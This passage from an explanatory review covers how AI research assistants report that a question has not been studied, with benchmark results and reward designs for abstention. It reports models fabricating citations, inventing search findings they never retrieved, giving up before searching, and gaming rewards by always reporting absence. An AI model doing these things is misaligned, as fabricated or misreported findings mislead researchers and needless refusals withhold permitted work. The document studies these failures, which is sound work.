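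The study has other limits. Most of the questions concern machine learning, where several groups often work on closely related problems, so hedging may be less common in fields with fewer near matches. The sample is small, at 40 questions, and Astra's 8 per cent is three answers, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 18 per cent. AI models did the grading. Two models labelled the answers and agreed on 87 per cent of them, and another model settled the rest. Astra itself judged how closely each cited paper matched the question. It marked 28 claims in the other systems' answers wrong, and those systems also rejected 25 of them.

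An assistant should still express uncertainty about papers that its search may have missed. The systems instead hedged about what the related papers had established, which they could check by reading them. "Nobody seems to have studied this, but I did not search theses" is plainer and more cautious than "this has been substantially studied, though your exact setting may be open."

### Describing what the nearest studies found

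A report that no studies exist often describes the results of near matches, and models make mistakes in those descriptions too. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvidence, a benchmark built from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each of its 284 questions asks how an outcome under one treatment compared with the same outcome under another. Models received the studies the reviewers had used and chose among five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

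The best of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62 per cent of questions. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and often chose a more definite answer. In one example, reviewers had compared the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction with early and delayed HIV treatment. One study found no significant difference and another found a higher risk. The model answered "higher". The reviewers were uncertain because there were very few cases and some of the people diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received.

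A model can also turn inconclusive studies into a finding of no difference. Another question was whether survival differs when untrained bystanders give CPR with continuous chest compressions or with pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials on its own showed a significant difference in survival, so the model answered "no difference". When pooled, they showed survival 21 per cent higher with continuous compressions (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 46 per cent). Altman and Bland described the same mistake with the trials of clot-dissolving drugs.

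These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. MedEvidence also can't show how models word a report when there are no studies, because it excludes reviews that found no valid studies (2025 preprint of *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*). Its label "insufficient data" covers both outcomes that nobody had measured and outcomes with too little data to analyse, which a report of absence has to distinguish.

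If the two call-centre trials were small and had wide confidence intervals, the assistant should write that they "could not show whether errors rose or fell". Writing "found no difference" would suggest that standing desks had been tested and made no difference, and might put the user off a worthwhile trial.

### A template and an example

The reviewing guidance and Zyskind's results suggest a report with six parts.

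| Part | What to write | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the search found a study, and how likely it is that one exists anyway | Calling an open question "partly studied" |
| Question | What would have counted as a study, including borderline cases | Narrowing the question without telling the user |
| Search | Databases, date, queries, how many records the assistant found and read, and any test of the search | "A comprehensive search" |
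| Nearest studies | What each one tested, and which part of the question it leaves unanswered | Presenting a near match as the answer |
| Not searched | Places where a study could plausibly be | Listing only the tools that the assistant has |
| What would change the verdict | A source to check or a person to ask | "More research is needed" |

Here is a poor report on the standing-desk question:

> Yes, to a large extent. Randomised trials have already examined standing desks and errors at work, notably in call-centre staff, whose job closely resembles air traffic control. Your exact setting may still be open. A comprehensive search found no evidence that standing desks reduce controllers' errors. More research is needed.

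A better report of the same imaginary search might read:

> I found no randomised trial of whether standing desks reduce air traffic controllers' errors, and probably nobody has published one. I would put the chance that a published trial exists at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5. I looked for trials that randomly assigned controllers to a standing or ordinary desk and counted their errors. I would have accepted trials of height-adjustable desks, trials with trainees in simulators, and conference abstracts. On 3 December 2026 I searched PubMed, Scopus and one trial register, and read the title and abstract, or the register entry, for all 5,000 results. When I tested the search terms, the desk terms found 18 of 20 known trials of standing desks, and the controller terms found 18 of 20 known studies of controllers. The exact queries are attached. The nearest studies are two small randomised trials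 in call-centre staff, which counted errors but could not show whether standing desks raised or lowered them. A survey asked controllers whether they would like standing desks, but did not test any. I did not search theses, aviation authorities' internal reports or Chinese-language journals, and a trial in any of those could change this answer. Your aviation authority's human-factors staff would be the best people to ask first, since a trial would have needed an authority's cooperation.

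Few statements in the poor report are plainly false, but it would probably leave the user believing that somebody had nearly done the trial already. Its "no evidence" could have any of the phrase's four usual meanings, and after a sentence about trials, many readers would take it to mean that the desks had failed. The user also can't check the search, because the report doesn't list the databases searched or the date.

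The range in the better report comes from the formula for an unsuccessful search. The calculation assumes a 10 to 40 per cent chance beforehand that somebody had published such a trial, and a 60 to 80 per cent chance that the search would have found it. The test on known studies suggests about 81 per cent for the second figure, but such tests tend to overestimate it, and the search left out Chinese journals. Without a basis for these figures, the assistant should leave out the range and the word "probably". If the trial register had been offline that day, the report should have listed it among the places not searched.

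Many users won't read six paragraphs. Cumpston and colleagues ask authors to write an abstract that makes sense on its own and matches the full review's conclusions, because some people will read only the abstract. A short version of the better report could be: "I found no such trial in PubMed, Scopus or one trial register on 3 December, and probably nobody has published one. The nearest are two small trials in call-centre staff. I did not search theses, aviation authorities' reports or Chinese journals." The assistant can then offer the rest to anyone who wants to check it.

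## How models fail when there is nothing to find

To report well that no studies exist, a model has to search properly, notice that no study fits, and say so. Instead, models sometimes invent a reference, answer a question that has no answer, or decline to answer before searching.

### Invented references

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues measured how often models make up references when they can't search the web. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. Each answer had to include the title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper. The models came from eight developers and dated from March 2023 to May 2026. The team searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref,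 OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if no paper matched.

The models fabricated a reference in 55.4 per cent of 24,518 responses. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, at 98.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, at 10.2 per cent, but it declined 52.1 per cent of the requests, and 21.3 per cent of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9 per cent of requests, and every other model declined less than 3 per cent. The five models released in 2026 had a fabrication rate of 35.3 per cent.

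These rates show how readily a model working from memory will invent a paper when someone asks for one. They do not apply to assistants that search, which can copy a reference from a database. The prompt also implied that a suitable paper existed, whereas a user who asks "has anyone studied this?" allows for the answer "no". And the team didn't check whether any real paper supported each passage, so the test can't show how models behave when none does.

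Models may be especially likely to fabricate when a question hasn't been studied. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports signs that models fabricate more on subjects with little coverage in their training data. In economics, over 30 per cent of GPT-3.5's citations were to papers that didn't exist, and its reliability fell as the prompts became more specialised.

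Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, came closer to testing what happens when there is nothing to cite. They asked two commercial models to write about a set of subtopics, some of which the available papers did not cover. The models fabricated up to 25 per cent of their citations and did not flag the missing evidence. When instructed to use only approved evidence, the same models fabricated no citations and marked where evidence was missing.

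Search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten assistants with web search. Depending on the assistant, 3 to 13 per cent of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate, 13.3 per cent, but OpenAI's had only 3.5 per cent, so long research reports don't have to contain many invented links. The archive is incomplete, and a wrong address can accompany a real study, so the share of invented studies could be lower. The assistants date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

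Users can check a reference in a few minutes. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) describes a procedure in which the checker first follows the DOI and compares the title, first author, year and journal of the paper it leads to with those in the reference. If the DOI fails, the checker tries the link, and if that fails too, searches for the title.

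A working DOI does not show that a citation is correct, because it may belong to another paper. One model that Topaz and colleagues tested gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, point out that an assistant can open the wrong paper through such an identifier and then quote it accurately, which leaves the title as the only visible sign of the mistake. Odd co-authors are another warning sign. Even when the title and identifier matched a real paper, the author list was right only 52 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the model had usually kept the first author and invented the others.

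A published paper can cite a study that doesn't exist. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 of them, or about one paper in 890. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. An assistant that follows citations could therefore find a trial that another model invented, so it should open the trial's own report before saying that the trial exists.

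### Answering a question that has no answer

A model can also give an unsupported answer without inventing a source. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by researchers at Apple and Duke University, tested whether search makes such answers more likely. It used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some were about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or lacked a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state).

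With search, nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent. Their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell 7.0 points, from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. The paper reports these changes relative to the starting values, as a gain of 24.0 per cent and a loss of 12.8 per cent.

Most of that loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, as the scores for individual models show.

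| Models | Accuracy on answerable questions, without and with search | Abstention on unanswerable questions, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, as published | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% |
| The other eight | 58.0% → 70.7% | 52.7% → 50.2% |

The nine published scores for abstention without search actually average 53.6 per cent, so the overall loss may be nearer 6 points. Questions about things nobody knows are the most similar to questions nobody has studied, and on these the other eight models abstained about 63 per cent of the time with or without search. The study is therefore weak evidence that search in general makes models answer when they shouldn't, though it better supports the finding that these models, from 2024 and 2025, answered about half of the unanswerable questions either way.

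Allowing more searches made one model worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions. When the researchers raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19 searches, it abstained on these questions less and less often, while its accuracy on answerable ones stopped improving after about seven searches.

The search results mattered much more. Six models abstained on only 16 to 20 per cent of unanswerable questions when all the retrieved evidence seemed to support an answer, but on 89 to 99 per cent when all of it indicated that the question had no answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since those well known to be unanswerable are more likely to have pages that say so. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the collection raised abstention only from 50.2 to 53.8 per cent, perhaps partly because the search ranked them too low. Real documents of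 this kind are scarce in the scientific literature, where an empty review may state that nobody has run a certain trial but few other papers do.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 889 harder questions. Each question requires two to five steps of reasoning, one of which can't be completed because a fact is unknown, a premise is false or a detail is missing. A response counted as correct only if it identified that problem. Each model could search an old copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. The table shows results for four of the ten models.

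| Model | Correct refusals, without and with search | Unsupported answers, without and with search | Used every search and gave no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% → 25.2% | 68.8% → 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% → 26.8% | 47.4% → 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% → 42.9% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% → 16.2% | 47.2% → 26.1% | 54.8% |

Search lowered the rate of correct refusals for nine of the ten models, but eight of the ten also gave fewer unsupported answers with search. They lost correct refusals largely because they kept searching until they reached the limit and then gave no reply. The researchers didn't ask for a final answer at that point. If they had, some models might have refused correctly. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for assistants as people normally use them.

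Current models seem to do better on questions about the literature. When Zyskind gave six systems the same papers on 40 open questions, five never called a question studied and GPT-6-Astra did so once, though all six often hedged. The risk of treating an open question as studied grows as the question becomes more plausible. Zyskind also combined real scientific terms into 83 open questions, ranging from nonsensical to plausible. Answers implied that earlier work had at least partly settled 1 per cent of the nonsensical questions, 7 per cent of the far-fetched ones and 19 per cent of the plausible ones. Researchers mostly ask plausible questions, so a test made up of absurd ones would make an assistant look safer than it is.

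A user can often expose an unsupported answer by asking which study it comes from, and who took part in that study.

### Declining questions that have answers

Models can also decline when the answer is available, and giving them a few papers can make them decline more often. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti developed Munin, an assistant that a research group can run on its own computers with its own papers. They tested it on 199 questions whose source papers were all in its collection. With no papers to consult, Qwen3.8-27B declined 4 per cent of the questions and got 39 per cent right. When the prompt included the five highest-ranked documents from a search, it declined 50 per cent and got 21 per cent right. An older Qwen model declined 23 per cent without papers and 75 per cent with the five documents.

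Fischer and colleagues explain that when the five documents lacked the answer, the models concluded that they couldn't answer. But five abstracts contain little of what a collection of papers does, so an answer missing from them could easily be elsewhere in the collection. When Munin let the same two models search repeatedly and read whole papers, they declined about 7 per cent of the questions and got 87 per cent right. A refusal that mentions only "the provided documents" is therefore a reason to ask how many documents there were and how the assistant chose them.

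A model may also give up before it has looked. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, GPT-6-Astra answered "insufficient evidence" in 39 per cent of runs on recognition questions that had an answer. It typically did so after using its tools twice, and in most of these runs it never viewed an image. GPT-6.1-Sol declined in 30 per cent of runs, but GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 declined in under 5 per cent, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the whole explanation. A research assistant could likewise report "no evidence found" after a single query, although these questions were not about the literature. Users can recognise this if the assistant provides a record of its searches.

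Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers and gave them to eight models without the papers. Every question had an option to abstain. One version included the right answer among the choices, and the other replaced it with a wrong answer. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0 per cent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 per cent for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available.

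Astra's abstentions were partly justified. The published scores imply that, on questions where the right answer was present, about 92 per cent of the answers Astra chose were right, compared with about 58 per cent for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained. But Sol answered more of these questions correctly, about 58 per cent against Astra's 34 per cent. A user who can check answers might prefer Sol, while one who can't would be safer with Astra.

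Standard scores can reward declining too much. One common measure is the F1 score for abstention, which combines two proportions:

- *Abstention precision* is the share of abstentions that were correct.
- *Abstention recall*, as Wilcox and colleagues define it, is the number of correct abstentions divided by that number plus all wrong answers.

Astra had the highest F1 score of the eight models, 0.618. A model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. Half of its abstentions would be correct, so its precision would be 0.5, and it would give no wrong answers, so its recall would be 1. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.667.

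*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench, a widely used test, mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones so that a model can't score well by declining everything. The Arctic test did the same, yet the model that declined most still scored highest on F1. Testers therefore also need to report how many answerable questions a model got right. A score based only on whether a model answers or abstains also gives no credit for useful partial answers. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) makes this point about company assistants that may see only some of the relevant files, but can often give a useful partial answer if they state clearly what is missing. For a question nobody has studied, the equivalent of such an answer is a report that no studies exist.

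In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the models too rarely refused questions that had no answer. When they did refuse, they gave the right reason why the question had no answer in 85 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

### Saying that one named paper does not exist

Models do much better when the user asks about a particular paper that doesn't exist. Fischer and colleagues gave Munin 100 such requests. Eighty contained a made-up DOI, and 20 described an imaginary paper by its title and main claim. Munin could search the web as well as its own collection. With the two Qwen models, it correctly refused 98 and 100 of the requests. With a third model, gpt-oss-20b, it refused at least 72, and most of the other runs ended without a reply. None of the three models produced a false local citation.

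That last result covers only false local citations, in which a model gave the DOI of a real paper in Munin's own collection as though it were the one requested. It excludes invented DOIs and wrong papers from the web. The scoring flagged two of the older Qwen model's responses and four of gpt-oss-20b's as possible fabrications of some other kind. Finding no false local citations in 100 requests is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent for each model, by the rule of thumb for zero counts.

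Checking whether a DOI exists is also easier than finding out whether anyone has studied a question. A DOI works only if somebody has registered it, so the register is complete, and the assistant can make the closed-world assumption that no paper has an unregistered DOI. It doesn't need to think of synonyms or judge partial matches.

A paper described in words is harder to check, but a good database still helps a lot. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 real computer-science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model found no paper for 30 per cent of them using web search alone, and for between 1 and 2 per cent with access to DBLP, a computer-science bibliography. Suppose a described paper has a 30 per cent chance of existing before the search. At these failure rates, an empty result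 lowers that chance to about 11 per cent after web search and under 1 per cent after DBLP. But Szeider took all 104 papers from DBLP, so the database was certain to contain them. Even with DBLP, the model returned the wrong paper about 15 per cent of the time, because some descriptions fitted several papers.

An assistant asked whether anyone has tested standing desks in air traffic controllers has no register to consult and no title to match. Suppose another chatbot has told the user about a trial with 84 controllers that found an 11 per cent fall in errors. Even if the assistant shows beyond reasonable doubt that this paper is invented, somebody could still have run a real trial and published it under another title.

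## How to train models and design tools to report a miss

Developers usually train search agents with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores the same as reporting a miss. Suppose the model can't find a trial of standing desks in air traffic controllers, and its best guess has a 2 per cent chance of matching the expected answer. Guessing then earns an average of 0.02 points, compared with 0 for "I found no trial".

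In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument about the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing can still raise the score whenever a search fails. The team restated the argument in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

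A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, abstaining scores 0 and the model's answer has a chance *c* of being right, then answering earns c − k(1 − c) points on average. This is more than zero only if

c > k / (1 + k)

So the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure when k = 1, 75 per cent when k = 3 and 90 per cent when k = 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

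Telling a model about the penalty may not be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models of the time rarely abstained even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points, a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above 99 per cent confidence. The paper attributes this to thousands of training steps that favoured any answer over none, and recommends including the penalty in the training reward.

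### How training removes abstention

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how quickly training can make a search agent abstain less often. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the recipe behind Search-R1, an agent that searches Wikipedia. The reward counted only answers that matched the expected one, and every training question had an answer. For the test, they deleted the passages that answered a separate set of questions. The model abstained on 47 per cent of these questions before training and on 3 to 14 per cent after 100 training steps, depending on the run. The prompt allowed it to abstain throughout.

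The original 47 per cent abstention rate did not reflect much ability to tell when evidence was missing, though. All the models that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there. Training therefore removed a general tendency to abstain, and restoring that tendency would not by itself teach a model when to abstain.

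### Rewarding "I don't know" when every attempt fails

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, reward "I don't know" only on questions that seem to be beyond the model. Their method builds on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model attempts each question several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. BAPO works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a question, and each earns up to 1 point for how closely its answer matches the expected one.
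2. If any attempt is right, "I don't know" earns nothing, because the model can evidently answer the question.
3. If no attempt is right, each "I don't know" earns 0.5.

In a preliminary experiment with this rule alone, the model began to give up on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less. BAPO therefore limits the reward for "I don't know" in two ways. Early in training, the reward applies only if the model gives that answer on fewer than 5 per cent of questions. It applies fully only once accuracy stops improving. Even then, it doesn't apply to any question on which the eight attempts produced four or more different answers, since the model still seems to be exploring.

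The switches have a large effect. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the full method said "I don't know" to 17 per cent of test questions and got 45 per cent right. Without the switches, it said so to 35 per cent and got 38 per cent right. When "I don't know" always earned 0.5, it said so to 53 per cent and got 31 per cent right.

To check whether the refusals were sensible, Liu and colleagues gave the refused questions to a model trained only to answer correctly. With the 7-billion-parameter versions, that model failed on 77 per cent of them. Ordinary training would therefore have enabled the model to answer about a quarter of the refused questions.

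The rule in step 3 has a weakness when applied to reports of absence. Eight attempts by one model on one index can all fail because the model chose poor search terms, and BAPO then rewards "I don't know" as much as it does when the index lacks the answer.

### Setting the reward question by question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, describe abstention-aware reinforcement learning, or AWA-RL, which sets a different reward for abstaining on each question. Before this training starts, an earlier version of the model tries the questions, which gives an estimate of *c*, its chance of getting each one right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns

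1 − c^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. Suppose the model gets a question right 20 per cent of the time. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.8 and answering earns 0.2 on average. With γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best, abstaining earns only about 0.28. At that setting the model gains by answering whenever its chance of success exceeds about 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at γ = 1.

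AWA-RL prevents overuse of abstention by comparing how often the model abstains across a batch of questions with the rate expected from the estimates. The reward for abstaining rises if the model abstains too rarely and falls if it abstains too often, reaching −1 if it abstains on every question.

Simpler methods failed badly. When abstaining earned a fixed reward of only 0.05, a model trained from scratch abstained on 99.9 per cent of questions. Zhang and colleagues also mixed unanswerable questions into ordinary training. When these made up 30 per cent of the mixture, a model trained from scratch abstained on 52 per cent of test questions, but one first trained on a stronger model's examples abstained on only 2 per cent.

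After the same preparation, AWA-RL reduced wrong answers from about 44 to 28 per cent of all questions, while right answers fell only from 55 to 53 per cent, which is a good exchange for most users. But the team had removed training questions that the model failed on every attempt, because GRPO learns little from them about how to answer. Questions that nobody has studied would look the same and could be removed too. The method also ties abstention to the model's weaknesses, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this could mean more refusals on subjects that models tend to know less about, such as minority cultures.

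### Training on questions whose evidence is missing

*EchoSpec* adds questions for which abstaining is the right answer, because the trainers have deleted the evidence. Its reward has four levels:

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly after retrieving the main evidence, or abstains when that evidence is missing | 1 |
| Answers correctly without having retrieved the evidence | 0.25 |
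| Abstains when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.1 |

By the formula above, a penalty of 0.1 would deter only guesses with less than a 9 per cent chance of being right, but it still helped. The model abstained on 40 per cent of questions with missing evidence in a run with the penalty, compared with 21 per cent in a similar run without it.

Yang and colleagues also found that standard GRPO cancels out the size of the penalty. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group of six attempts has two abstentions and four wrong answers, each abstention counts as +1.41 and each wrong answer as −0.71, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. Trained this way, the model soon abstained on 61 to 79 per cent of questions that it could have answered. EchoSpec omits the division. The same effect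 may explain why a fixed reward of just 0.05 ruined Zhang and colleagues' model, since in a group with no right answers it would have as much effect as a much larger reward.

EchoSpec is named after "echoes", several pages that repeat the same false claim. Eight echoes overturned 58 to 73 per cent of the answers that agents without EchoSpec training had got right, mostly because the echoes filled the top results and the agents stopped searching. EchoSpec first trains the model on examples in which an agent keeps searching until it reaches the original source. These examples alone reduced the share of overturned answers to 47 per cent, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 29 per cent. A literature assistant needs the same persistence if eight web pages mention an invented standing-desk trial, because it can discover that the trial has no report only by searching for one.

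The trained Qwen model abstained on 38 per cent of questions with missing evidence and 28 per cent of those with the evidence intact. A Llama model trained the same way did better, abstaining on 53 and 25 per cent respectively. Both learned to distinguish the two cases to some extent, but the Qwen model still answered most of the questions with missing evidence.

All three methods lower accuracy slightly but make the remaining answers more reliable. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the same base model rewarded only for right answers. The teams used different questions, so the rows aren't comparable.

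| Method | Right answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers, as a share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| BAPO, by Liu and colleagues | 51.7% → 50.5% | 51.7% → 57.8% |
| AWA-RL, by Zhang and colleagues | 55.2% → 52.9% | 55.9% → 66.2% |
| EchoSpec, by Yang and colleagues | 36.5% → 34.9% | 37.2% → 47.1% |

These gains may not carry over to other conditions. When Yang and colleagues ran the published AWA-RL model on questions with missing evidence, it never abstained. In 60 per cent of runs on one of their two test sets, it tried to search again after reaching their limit of four searches. Zhang and colleagues had trained it with up to 20 turns, so the limit may have stopped it before it would have abstained.

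### A search tool that can report a miss

Most people who build on commercial models can't retrain them, but they can change what the search tool returns. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens when a tool returns a message that it found nothing reliable instead of its usual list of passages.

They used 21 million Wikipedia passages and two sets of questions, 257 from one benchmark and 300 from another. Each agent answered every question twice, once with the index intact and once with an *index hole*, which they made by deleting the articles that answered the question and any other passage that contained the answer. The agents received almost 267,000 passages during the runs with holes, and a full check found the answer in none of them, so a correct answer in these runs had to come from the model's memory.

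With the ordinary tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on an average of 24.4 per cent of the questions with holes. When the tool instead returned "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the index might lack the information, they abstained on 83.7 per cent, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5 to 10.5 per cent. Telling them in the system prompt to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence raised abstention only to 32.3 per cent.

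The average hides large differences between models. Qwen3-32B abstained on almost all of the 257 questions, while Haiku abstained on only 34 per cent. Qwen3-32B also gave up after a single search on nearly every question. That was right in this test, where the "no reliable results" message was never wrong, but it would often be a mistake in a literature search. A search for "standing desk" might correctly return that message even though a second search, for "sit-stand consoles", would find the trial.

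When given the message, Search-R1 searched more before answering but abstained on under 1 per cent of questions. In 72 per cent of the runs it got wrong, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. In one run, it received the message four times and no passages, then wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is worse for a user than an ordinary guess because it looks like the result of a search.

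Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. The message raised their average abstention only from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent. They answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and about 43 per cent wrongly, although the automatic scoring probably overstates the wrong answers. The system-prompt instruction raised their abstention more, to 17.3 per cent. But with Opus it mostly removed right answers, which fell from 42 to 22 per cent of the 257 questions, while wrong answers fell only from 53 to 51 per cent.

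Answering trivia from memory is reasonable if the user just wants the answer. But a literature assistant that generates a trial from memory should search for it by name and describe it as unconfirmed if the search doesn't find it.

### What the message should say

The wording of the message also made a difference. The table shows how often, on average, the two Qwen models and Haiku abstained on questions with holes.

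| What the tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% |
| The usual passages, with a warning that they might be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare failure code | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation, and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The advice helped Haiku most, raising its abstention by 23 points over the explanation alone. The warning hardly helped, because the models kept using the passages they could see. With the ordinary tool, 65 per cent of the agents' wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage.

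This is awkward for literature search, where the irrelevant passages may include near matches that a good report should mention. A tool could return the message first and supply the nearest papers, labelled as near matches, only when the agent asks for them. The message could also include the index name, the number of matching records and the date, all of which the agent will need for its report. Chandradevan and colleagues did not test either idea.

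### Why tools seldom know that they have missed

In the experiments above, the tool could identify every hole because the experimenters had made them. A real tool has to infer a miss from its search results, but irrelevant passages can score highly if they share enough words with the query.

Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors. The simplest used 14 statistics of the search scores, such as the top score and the gap to the next. Another used a *reranker*, a model that scores how well each passage fits the query. They set both to send false messages on about 5 per cent of answerable questions, and also tried the reranker at 10 per cent. The last detector used a language model to check whether each passage could support an answer, with no limit on false messages. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B, for the 257 questions and then for the 300.

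| Detector | Questions with holes that triggered a message | Answerable questions that triggered one | Abstention on questions with holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 15%, 12% |
| Score statistics | 16%, 37% | 5%, 7% | 26%, 26% |
| Reranker, strict | 26%, 39% | 4%, 6% | 29%, 32% |
| Reranker, looser | 46%, 61% | 8%, 11% | 45%, 45% |
| Language model as judge | 61%, 71% | 28%, 34% | 54%, 57% |
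| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 91%, 97% |

The judge caught the most misses, but its messages are weaker evidence than the strict reranker's that the index lacks an answer. If there is a 30 per cent chance beforehand that the index can answer the question, that chance falls to 6 or 7 per cent after a message from the strict reranker, but only to 17 per cent after one from the judge, because the judge sends so many false messages. These false messages also reduced Haiku's accuracy on the 300 questions from 54 to 45 per cent when the index was intact.

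An agent that runs more queries has more chances to receive a false message. Haiku, which searched more than the Qwen models, received at least one false message from the score-based detector on 12 to 14 per cent of answerable questions, although the team had used Qwen's queries to set the detector to 5 per cent. A literature assistant may run 30 queries for one question, so it should treat each message as information about one query and decide whether a study exists only after considering the whole search.

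The search method affects how many misleading passages reach the agent. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* compared six methods on 378 documents about sensors that track particles in physics experiments. A *hybrid* method, which combined matching by words with matching by meaning, put a passage that supported the answer among its top five results for 91.7 per cent of the 48 answerable questions in the main test. A *graph-based* method, which started from the hybrid results and followed links between related concepts, such as a type of sensor and a kind of radiation damage, did so for 35.4 per cent.

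On questions that the collection couldn't answer, the graph-based method was more likely to return plausible passages that didn't support the claim. An assistant using the hybrid method correctly abstained on all 12 such questions in the main test. A sample that small is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22 per cent, and nobody had checked every passage to confirm that the questions were unanswerable. The results suggest using precise search to decide whether a study exists, and graph-based search to look for near matches and new vocabulary.

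### From "unknown" to a report of absence

The methods so far mostly teach or prompt a model to answer "unknown", which is a generic refusal. None of them checks whether the model describes its search accurately or names the nearest studies. Training that rewards a model for reporting that no studies exist must also penalise it for reporting this when studies do exist.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closest to this. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that can't be settled from the information given, and the reward depends on both abstaining and correctly explaining what is missing. According to the paper, the small model handled unanswerable questions roughly as well as much larger systems. The same approach could work for literature search, but the model would have to explain what it searched as well as which study is missing.

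A reward for the full report could score several parts separately, and a model could find a way to game each of them.

| Part of the report | How to score it | How a model could game it | A possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Compare it with the known status of the question | Always reporting that no study exists | Mix studied and unstudied questions |
| Definition of the question | Compare it with what the user asked | Adding conditions until no study qualifies | Fix the definition before the search starts |
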